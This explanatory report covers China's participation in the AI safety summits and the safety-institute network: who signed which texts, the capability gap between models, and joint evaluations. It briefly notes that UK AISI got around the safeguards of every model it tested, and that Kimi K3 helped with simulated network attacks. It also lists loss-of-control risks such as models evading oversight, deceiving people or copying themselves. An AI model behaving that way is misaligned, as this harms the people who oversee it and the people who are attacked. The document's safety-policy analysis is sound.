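# Including or Excluding China from AI Safety Summits and Safety Institute Networks

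## What the summits and institutes are, and what taking part can mean

Since 2023, governments have met at a series of summits on the risks of advanced AI. Some have also set up public bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, to study and test "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build the leading models, and Chinese companies come second.

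China takes part in some of these arrangements but not others. Britain invited China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and China signed the declaration there. It has never belonged to the network that links the institutes, and in February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Governments still disagree about how much China should take part.

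### The summit series

An AI safety summit is a meeting of a few days at which heads of government, ministers, AI companies and researchers discuss the possible benefits and harms of advanced AI. It usually ends with a text that governments can sign. The summits have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The host government chooses the theme and decides whom to invite, so China's presence has depended on each summit's host.

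| Summit | Date | Host |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland |

Switzerland counts the 2027 Geneva summit as the fifth and has given it the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will work with Switzerland on the Geneva summit and then host the 2028 summit, according to the Hindustan Times report *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva*.

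The summit names in the table changed along with the agenda. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring described a shift from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", with India steering the talks away from governance and towards putting AI to use. Taking part in New Delhi therefore meant joining a rather different discussion from the one at Bletchley Park.

### What an AI safety institute does

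*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) defines these institutes broadly, as government-backed organisations with a responsibility for reducing AI risks. Some work mostly on privacy, bias or harmful content, while others look at catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure or a system that escapes human control. The British and American institutes, which came first, were new government organisations, while Canada, France and India built theirs out of existing research centres. Several have since dropped "safety" from their names, including the British one, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

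The British and American institutes spend much of their effort on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. UK AISI's first public report drew on two years of such tests in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology, and the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

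For example, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026, the two institutes tested its hacking ability together and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it instructions and a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence about well-guarded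 targets.

The evaluators ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most each model could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked nothing, and the model helped with the attacks when asked. A team that left the American safeguards on might have found a much smaller American lead. In joint testing, institutes from several countries evaluate the same model with agreed methods and compare results. Most of the work is agreeing on details such as whether safeguards are on.

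### Why China's place is in dispute

China's claim to take part rests on what its companies can build. Estimates of the quality of their models vary, partly because they are based on different measures.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. That comparison covers models up to December 2025, but estimates from late 2026 are similar. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers and research charity 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind American ones, and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the lag at six to seven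 months. These later figures are so close to Epoch's that they may well share its data, so it would be rash to count them as separate confirmations.

CAISI and its closest partner, UK AISI, reported opposite trends in the gap between Chinese and American models within about two months of each other. In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had seen, and placed it about eight months behind the American leaders, with the gap growing. DeepSeek's own report had put the model roughly on a par with current American ones. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, noted that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index run by the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. UK AISI then placed the same DeepSeek model and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best American closed models, down from six to ten months for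 most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI has an interest in an American lead, but it also ran private tests, which a developer cannot prepare for, and that is a reason to take its lower marks seriously.

Other measures suggest the gap is very small. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 per cent, which it called the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

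For policy questions, months are a better measure of the gap between AI models than percentages, and most 2026 measurements in months fall between four and eight. Percentages on a capability index like Epoch AI's mean little because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) from any country have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, which Epoch equates to 8 points on its index. That is about 5 per cent of the 150 points scored by GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, but it is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

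Both camps can use a lag of that size to support their case. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that raised serious national security concerns in 2026, within months. It advises readers to expect any danger in the most powerful American models to appear in Chinese ones about half a year later. If that is right, a safety agreement without China would cover a new danger for about six months. A ChinaTalk analysis draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models (a technique called distillation), copying proven methods and using American chips, and that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If so, the United States could slow its own companies down without first reaching an agreement with Beijing. The disagreement depends on how much of China's progress would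 continue if American progress slowed, which nobody has been able to test.

The second reason for the dispute is that developers around the world use Chinese models. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built its own model on top of a Chinese one. Because the weights are public, any institute can download these models and test them without asking Beijing. But safety problems in the models also reach users in London or Seoul, and no government, including China's, can recall a model once people have copied it.

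The third is rivalry between the United States and China. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the two countries as in a contest over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. The commission advises Congress, which created it to monitor China, so its language is unsurprising, but the White House also titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". The United States has not hosted a summit. Three of the four hosts so far, Britain, South Korea and France, are its treaty allies, and the fourth, India, has a disputed border with China.

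Better measurements of the US lead over China may not settle much. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that none of them had a clear answer, and that the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". She argues that selective evidence about talent, electricity and data sustains the fear of losing to China, even though repeated benchmarks put China months behind.

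### A ladder of participation

"Including China" can mean anything from inviting it to a dinner to sharing a file of security flaws with it. These forms of participation can be ranked by how much the parties have to reveal to one another.

1. Being invited. The host puts a country on the guest list. It may have to defend the choice at home, but it gives away nothing else.
2. Being in the room for the sensitive sessions. Summits can have large open meetings and small closed ones, and a delegation may sit in the first and miss the second.
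3. Signing a text. The summit declarations bind nobody in law. A signature does put a government on record, and others can hold its words up to it later.
4. Belonging to a standing body. Members meet between summits, see drafts and have a say in methods. The main example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.
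5. Testing models together. Institutes agree how to run a test and how to score it, then compare what they find. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance on the subject, which covers such matters as the settings under which a model produces its answers and the ways to draw out its full ability.
6. Sharing confidential findings. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about the purpose and method of a test but hold back some of the contents, such as data on chemical or biological weapons, or the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. Those contents are what partners on the top rung would hand to each other in private.

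Participants don't have to climb the rungs in order. A government can sign a text after missing the closed session, and two institutes could test a model together without belonging to any common body. British and American evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3, but this put neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government on the fifth rung, because having a model tested is different from testing one.

"China" also refers to several actors. The state can sign a declaration. State-linked institutes can do things the state does not do in its own name, though CnAISDA is hard to classify. Singer and colleagues found that its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. The association does not appear to test models itself, though some of its member institutions do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Companies can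 make promises about their own models, or let outsiders examine them, without a government signing anything. Individual scientists can go further still, and some Chinese researchers were writing and talking with Western colleagues about catastrophic AI risks before their government had a body for that purpose. A country can therefore be absent from one level of participation while one of its professors takes part, so a claim that China was "in" or "out" means little unless it is clear which of these actors took part, and in what.

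Breadth and depth describe a forum or agreement as a whole. Breadth is how many of the states that matter take part. Depth is how much more the forum or agreement makes its members do, share or disclose than they otherwise would.

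## Bletchley Park, 2023: China is invited and signs

### The invitation

On 19 September 2023, the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China to the first summit, although the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said the meeting would be open to "like-minded" countries. Relations with Beijing were bad, and a spying row was still running after news that police had arrested a researcher in the British parliament under the Official Secrets Act. The researcher said he was completely innocent, and Chinese officials told London that the affair was a fabrication. *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reports that Cleverly argued Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while leaving out one of the leading AI nations.

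Reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded. He avoided the question, called China an authoritarian country and a "significant challenge", and said that Britain should deal with it only when doing so served the British public. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said the government was still "working through" the nature of China's participation, according to Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden*. China Daily complained of British "flip-flopping" over the invitation.

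The best-known objection came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor. Sunak said at the Royal Society on 26 October that he had invited China, and within hours Truss published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. The Independent reported that she wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and had used technology to help oppress millions of people. She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. She also argued that the government should have been guided by its 2020 decision on Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment Dowden himself had ordered out of Britain's 5G networks, in a passage quoted in Telecoms.com's *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom China had put under sanctions in 2021, objected too. Other lawmakers asked why Britain would bring a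 technological rival and military threat into meetings on sensitive technology, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023).

Opposition in Washington is harder to document. *The Race to Regulate*, an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported considerable pushback from the United States, the European Union and Japan, but it named no officials, so the evidence is thin. Whatever American officials said in private, Vice-President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo both came to Bletchley Park, and Raimondo shared a stage with the Chinese delegate.

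Sunak defended the invitation by saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers, though he conceded that inviting China might not have been the easy choice. Britain also had more practical reasons. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that several G7 leaders were likely to stay away, so China's presence would give the summit more weight. It also described the invitation as consistent with Britain's official policy, which called China an "epoch-defining" challenge but allowed cooperation.

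China accepted the invitation, but its attendance remained uncertain. Dowden said on the radio that he expected the Chinese to come but would wait to see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China in mid-October, and Chatham House thought Beijing might be keeping open the option to withdraw late. In the end, Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

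### What China signed

On 1 November, the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories placed the main safety risks in frontier AI, along with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. People might misuse the models on purpose, or the models might behave in ways their makers did not intend. The signatories were most worried about cyber security and biotechnology. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models.

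The governments said they would build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks, and that each would write its own policies in response. They also said they would support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, and that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

The declaration is not binding. It contains no limit on any model, no duty to report to other governments, no body to check compliance and no deadline apart from the next meeting. Most of the promises are qualified by "as appropriate" or similar words, and the signatories noted twice that approaches could vary with national circumstances and laws. They told AI developers that they had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be transparent in a way that suited the context. The text does not cover military AI, chip exports or whether companies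 should publish their models' weights.

Even so, the Chinese government had signed a statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of control. It had also accepted that governments should develop evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools and their own expertise. So China endorsed state testing in principle on the first day, which matters for what happened on the second.

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee, was pleased that the Americans and Chinese had both signed. When PoliticsHome asked whether there were details on how they would work together, he said that was "the next step."

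### What Wu asked for

Wu spoke at the opening plenary, before the governments published the declaration. According to Reuters, he said that China was willing to talk more with all sides about AI safety and would contribute to an international mechanism with "global participation". He also said that countries of any size should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and should share what they know about it. Horsfall's opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, quoted him as also asking for AI technologies to reach the public "on open source terms". Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance.

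*Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) cites Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, who took the line in Wu's speech about every nation's right to AI as a reference to American chip controls. Drexel also noted that China benefits from the open release of models, which some in the West were starting to reconsider. Wu was therefore asking for a say in the rules and for continued access to technology that other countries were starting to restrict.

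Wu got part of what he wanted. The declaration has passages on inclusion, the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity. These suited Beijing, but they are weak evidence that China shaped the draft, because they would also have suited India, Kenya and Rwanda, which all signed. Wu got nothing in the text on open release or chips. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate on open-source models, in which some participants thought the models carried special risks and others thought they helped innovation and transparency. The summary also lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier, alongside other countries' projects.

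### Which rooms China was in on 2 November

Accounts seem to conflict on whether China took part in the second day. Dowden told Bloomberg TV on 1 November that there were sessions for "like-minded countries working together" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join those. Wu was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph the next day. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded, he did not answer directly and said that he had got the outcome he wanted. Yet on 3 November the Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) also placed him in closed-door meetings of "government leaders" that day.

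Two meetings ran at the same time, which explains most of the conflict. The programme published in October in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) planned for Sunak to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, brought "international counterparts" back together to agree next steps.

The evidence indicates that Wu attended Donelan's meeting but not Sunak's. Asian Lite (2023) had reported a week before that Chinese officials could come on both days but would not be invited to the second-day meeting on safety and security risks. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) named the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations among those due in Sunak's first session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, but did not list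 China. The Chinese ministry claimed attendance only at a ministerial meeting, although the Reuters headline called it a "leaders'" meeting. According to the Chair's Summary, digital ministers agreed to work together on a scientific report about frontier AI, and the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists China among the countries attached to that agreement.

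This is still an inference. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries, and Hall and Ray give no attendance list for the meetings they describe. Wu may also have joined another closed conversation, but no official document puts him in the session that produced the agreement on testing.

That agreement is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair on 2 November. It names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union as parties. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French firm Mistral AI. It does not list China or any Chinese company.

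China probably never had a chance to sign the agreement. The statement was made on behalf of the participants in "today's session", and Britain had signalled beforehand that China would not be there. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described the deal as one between "like-minded governments and AI companies". Reuters's wording does suggest a refusal: it wrote that China "did not back" the agreement and that China's ministry would not say why it "did not agree". Reuters also mentioned other possible explanations, including protocol, since Wu was junior to the leaders in the room. Protocol could explain a missing photograph, but not why Dowden had spoken of like-minded countries the day before.

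Of the 29 parties to the declaration, 18 are absent from the testing statement, including China, India, Brazil, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The list is essentially the G7 and the European Union plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The British government would have considered the Netherlands like-minded, so it seems to have picked a small group of close partners with an interest in testing rather than everyone except China, though China was excluded either way.

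It was also the more substantial of the two texts. The governments planned to build up their own capacity to test models, share methods, exchange staff and work towards common standards. They also planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with countries where a model was going to be deployed. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The text was worded as a set of plans and was no more binding than the declaration. But it described joint tests and the exchange of confidential findings, which require governments to disclose information to each other. China had signed only the declaration, which set out principles.

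### The case for inviting China, and what has happened since

Sunak's argument depended on China being a leading AI power, which in 2023 was partly a forecast. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technology at George Washington University, told Henshall and Gordon that having China there was "so important" because it was one of the two main developers of frontier models. He also said that ChatGPT sometimes beat Baidu's ErnieBot, then the Chinese equivalent, even on questions in Chinese. The forecast has held up well, since the best Chinese models now trail the American ones by only months.

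Sunak's claim that a serious plan needs China looks too strong for testing Chinese models, since the British and American institutes did not need Beijing's help to test Kimi K3. It looks much more convincing for anything that has to happen after the test. British evaluators can publish a worrying result, but only the Chinese government or the developer in Beijing can delay the next model because of it.

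Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued at the time that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without improving their relations in general. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War. Drexel doubted this argument. He said American diplomats often complained that China put its contest with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate, space debris and biological risks.

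Bletchley is a poor test of this disagreement because signing required almost nothing of China. The declaration repeatedly qualifies its commitments with "as appropriate". The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, is legally binding, and inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. An agreement like that would show whether Beijing puts the common interest first when doing so requires sacrifice.

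Drexel also suggested that Beijing's interests might change if Chinese leaders came to believe that chip controls made it impossible to keep up. They might then push for strict international rules to slow the Americans down. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier, so this motive has probably been weak.

### The case against, and what has happened since

Truss predicted that China would not abide by what it signed. It is hard to say whether she was right, because the declaration required so little. The nearest thing to a conflict concerns human rights, which the signatories recognised as needing attention, along with fairness and privacy. The same week, Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, pointed out that China was doing advanced research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, which he said was perhaps "somewhat counter" to the values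 it signs up to. Truss could fairly cite that, but it is difficult to call the surveillance a breach of the declaration, since governments made no promise in it about how they would treat their own citizens.

China has a good record on the few commitments that can be checked. Sunak said that every country had committed to nominate experts for the scientific report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes an advisory panel of nominees from the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, including China, as well as the European Union and the United Nations. Nominating an expert is easy, so this tells us little about how Beijing would treat a more demanding commitment.

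The other worry was that China would gain standing and access. It did gain some standing, as its vice-minister spoke from the same stage as the American commerce secretary, at a summit run by a country that had expelled Huawei from its networks. China's leaders have also used the summit since. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) found that they had repeatedly praised Bletchley's part in global AI governance. How much harm this does depends on whether one thinks China should have a voice in AI governance, and the critics of 2023 did not say what the added prestige would allow China to do.

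The access objection was stronger in principle, but Britain had largely dealt with it by keeping China out of the testing session. The first day consisted of round tables on risks and policies, which academics and campaigners also attended. Nothing in the official papers indicates that Wu saw test results or anything else confidential, and there is no sign of a leak at Bletchley. Critics could fairly reply that the next host might be less careful, since access depends on how each host arranges the sessions.

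Drexel also raised the possibility that taking part in safety talks might give Beijing time to develop its own AI. This would work only if the talks slowed the Americans, and nothing agreed on 1 November required American companies to slow down.

The political damage at home was also small. Days after the summit, Gill concluded in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak had weathered the row over China, and noted that Elon Musk, a star guest, had called Chinese involvement "essential".

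### What can be traced to China's signature

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Trager credited Britain with bringing China in and so creating a "continuing forum" for broad engagement. The summits did continue, but South Korea and France had already agreed to host the next ones by the time Sunak gave his closing speech, and it seems unlikely that either would have cancelled if China had stayed at home. China's signature had the smaller effect of making it easier for those hosts to invite China again.

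The scientific report is the outcome most plausibly due to China's invitation. Britain presented it as part of the commitment in the declaration, China was among the countries that agreed to it, and a Chinese nominee then sat on its advisory panel. Without the invitation, China would not have gained that seat by this route, though Britain might have found another. The seat does not show how much Chinese scientists contributed to the report.

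The declaration that China signed promised an "internationally inclusive" research network, but the network that governments built has a much weaker connection to it. That network links the AI safety institutes and is the most concrete cooperation to come out of Bletchley. It grew from the testing statement issued at Sunak's session, the one Bletchley text that China did not sign. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), issued in May 2024 by the same ten countries and the European Union, cites the testing statement from the "Bletchley Leaders' Session" as its starting point. Nine of the network's ten present members were parties to the testing statement, and Kenya is the exception.

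The United States and China held talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Bletchley and on much the same subject. The American account does not trace them to the summit. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), they followed the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Raimondo and Wu sharing a stage at Bletchley two weeks before that meeting may have helped the mood, but that is speculation.

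Singer's case for the invitation rests more on opinion inside China. He called it a politically difficult but correct decision, and reported that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China's AI community "since Bletchley". The summit may have contributed, but some of that concern was older. On 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel found this striking because the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and he suspected that the academics had cleared it with officials first. If he was right, some people in the Chinese government were ready to talk about these dangers before the summit.

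## Seoul, Paris and New Delhi: who signed what after Bletchley

China attended the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits and signed the main text at Paris and New Delhi. It did not sign at Seoul, where ministers agreed on the most detailed passage on severe risks of any summit so far.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where governments agreed three texts. Press accounts often merge them, which makes it hard to see what China stayed out of. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes all three.

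Leaders agreed two of the texts on 21 May. The Seoul Declaration describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals and supports the creation of AI safety institutes. Its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, describes how the institutes might work together, such as by exchanging information about models, building evaluations jointly and monitoring safety incidents. The leaders also said they wanted an international network "among key partners", which became the Network. The ten countries and the European Union that agreed both texts were exactly the parties that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley Park.

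On 22 May a wider group of 27 countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, one country fewer than at Bletchley. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China joined none of the three Seoul texts, while the United States and Britain joined all of them.

At Bletchley, governments had said only in general terms that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, ministers named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help a terrorist group or other non-state actor make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised their growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of such models when they are developed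 in their own countries. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the statement is not binding, but readers could later check whether the proposals had appeared.

Elmgren and Guest write in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit, but do not give the representatives' rank. They also write that China did not sign "the joint statement for countries in attendance", but the words they quote come from the Statement of Intent, which only the leaders' group issued. India, Switzerland and Kenya attended the summit and did not sign that text either, so China's absence from it is not evidence of a refusal.

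It is unclear which texts the hosts invited China to sign, and neither the texts nor Elmgren and Guest explain its absence. China probably never had the chance to sign the leaders' two texts. The leaders' group had met without China at Bletchley, and in the declaration it promised to protect "democratic values" and backed a G7 code of conduct for AI developers.

The ministers' statement does not contain the phrase about democratic values, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it, so it was hardly a text for democracies. China had signed a broadly similar list of concerns six months earlier and had people in Seoul, so the hosts may well have offered it the statement. If they did, the passage on outside evaluations could explain a refusal. China had several frontier developers and no national safety institute to do the testing, while most of the signatories had no such developers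 and gave up nothing by supporting evaluations of them. Another possible reason is that Beijing often says the United Nations should lead on AI governance. Elmgren and Guest argue that it nonetheless prefers to keep a seat in smaller Western-led groups, and attending without signing would fit both preferences. These are guesses, and a disagreement over wording would explain the outcome just as well.

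Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul despite the Chinese government's absence.

### Paris, February 2025

Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation to Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy, a much more senior representative than the vice-minister sent to Bletchley. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, reported that the officials kept a low profile. Other Chinese participants were more active. A group of research institutions announced CnAISDA, and Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French-backed alliance for environmentally sustainable AI, alongside 35 American and European technology companies.

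The main text from the Paris summit was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. According to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, 61 countries signed it, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The Paris signatories' priorities included wider access to AI, openness, the future of work and AI's energy use. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But they did not name any dangerous capabilities or include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by the Paris summit.

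Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security, according to a government spokesperson. Keir Starmer's government was also trying to stay close to the new US administration, and that may have influenced its decision.

The United States did not publish a comparable explanation. The best guide to its thinking is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He criticised heavy regulation, especially in Europe, and warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. He did not cite China's signature as the reason the United States did not sign. Geopolitechs reported that his attack on European rules shocked some of the Chinese visitors, who had assumed that the United States and the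 EU agreed about AI safety.

Britain and the United States declined to sign for largely different reasons. Britain said it wanted more on security, while Vance objected to regulation and was impatient with the whole subject of safety. A stronger safety text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but probably not the United States.

China does not seem to have published a reason for signing the Paris statement, but the text suited it. At Bletchley its delegate had asked for equal rights to develop AI and more attention to developing countries, and the Paris signatories made access and inclusion central to the statement. The statement also required nothing awkward of Beijing, such as letting outsiders examine Chinese models, so the signature is poor evidence of how much Beijing cares about safety.

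European governments, at least, did not have to decide on the spot whether to sign, because they had the text before Vance gave his speech. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a note that the Council's staff sent to member states on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The note attaches the statement, described as "to be adopted" in Paris, with a minor change to the title.

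### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi Declaration was the first main summit text since Bletchley that both China and the United States endorsed. It came out on 21 February, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

Sources differ on how many signed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations. Most likely, some governments endorsed it late. The embassy's list includes Britain,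 Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, which would be unlikely to agree together to a demanding commitment.

The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, one of which is security. Under that theme, the governments recognised the importance of secure AI systems, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". They also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". It does not mention frontier models, weapons, loss of human control or the safety institutes.

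Little is public about China's role in New Delhi beyond its endorsement of the declaration. The text describes its endorsers as participants gathered in New Delhi, which implies that China sent someone, but it does not give anyone's rank. China did get something it had failed to get at Bletchley, where its delegate wanted AI released on open-source terms and the declaration did not mention the subject. In New Delhi, governments agreed that open-source applications could, "where appropriate", help AI spread, and they twice mentioned respect for national sovereignty or national laws. India had its own reasons to want this language, so it would be rash to conclude that China influenced the drafting.

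### Geneva, June 2027

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the next summit two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety would therefore return to the agenda, but make up at most half of it. The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to shape the programme. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will not influence the agenda or the outcomes.

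The agenda may still change. On a visit to India in October 2026, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said his government was refining the themes, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also said he looked forward to India's participation.

As of 4 December 2026, no one has publicly announced an invitation to China for the 2027 Geneva summit, but one seems likely. Swiss officials said they chose the summit's name with inclusivity and neutrality in mind, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Switzerland and China also have good relations. Parmelin signed a renewed free-trade agreement in Beijing on 30 October, and on 23 November the foreign ministers, Ignazio Cassis and Wang Yi, discussed the opportunities and risks of AI at their yearly meeting, according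 to cash.ch's *Cassis und Wang Yi ziehen Bilanz zu Beziehungen Schweiz-China* (2026). That report does not mention the summit. It is harder to predict whether Switzerland will hold closed sessions for a smaller group, as Britain did, and whether China would be in them.

### Did admitting China weaken the safety content?

| Summit | China attended | China signed | US signed | Language on severe risk |
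|---|---|---|---|---|
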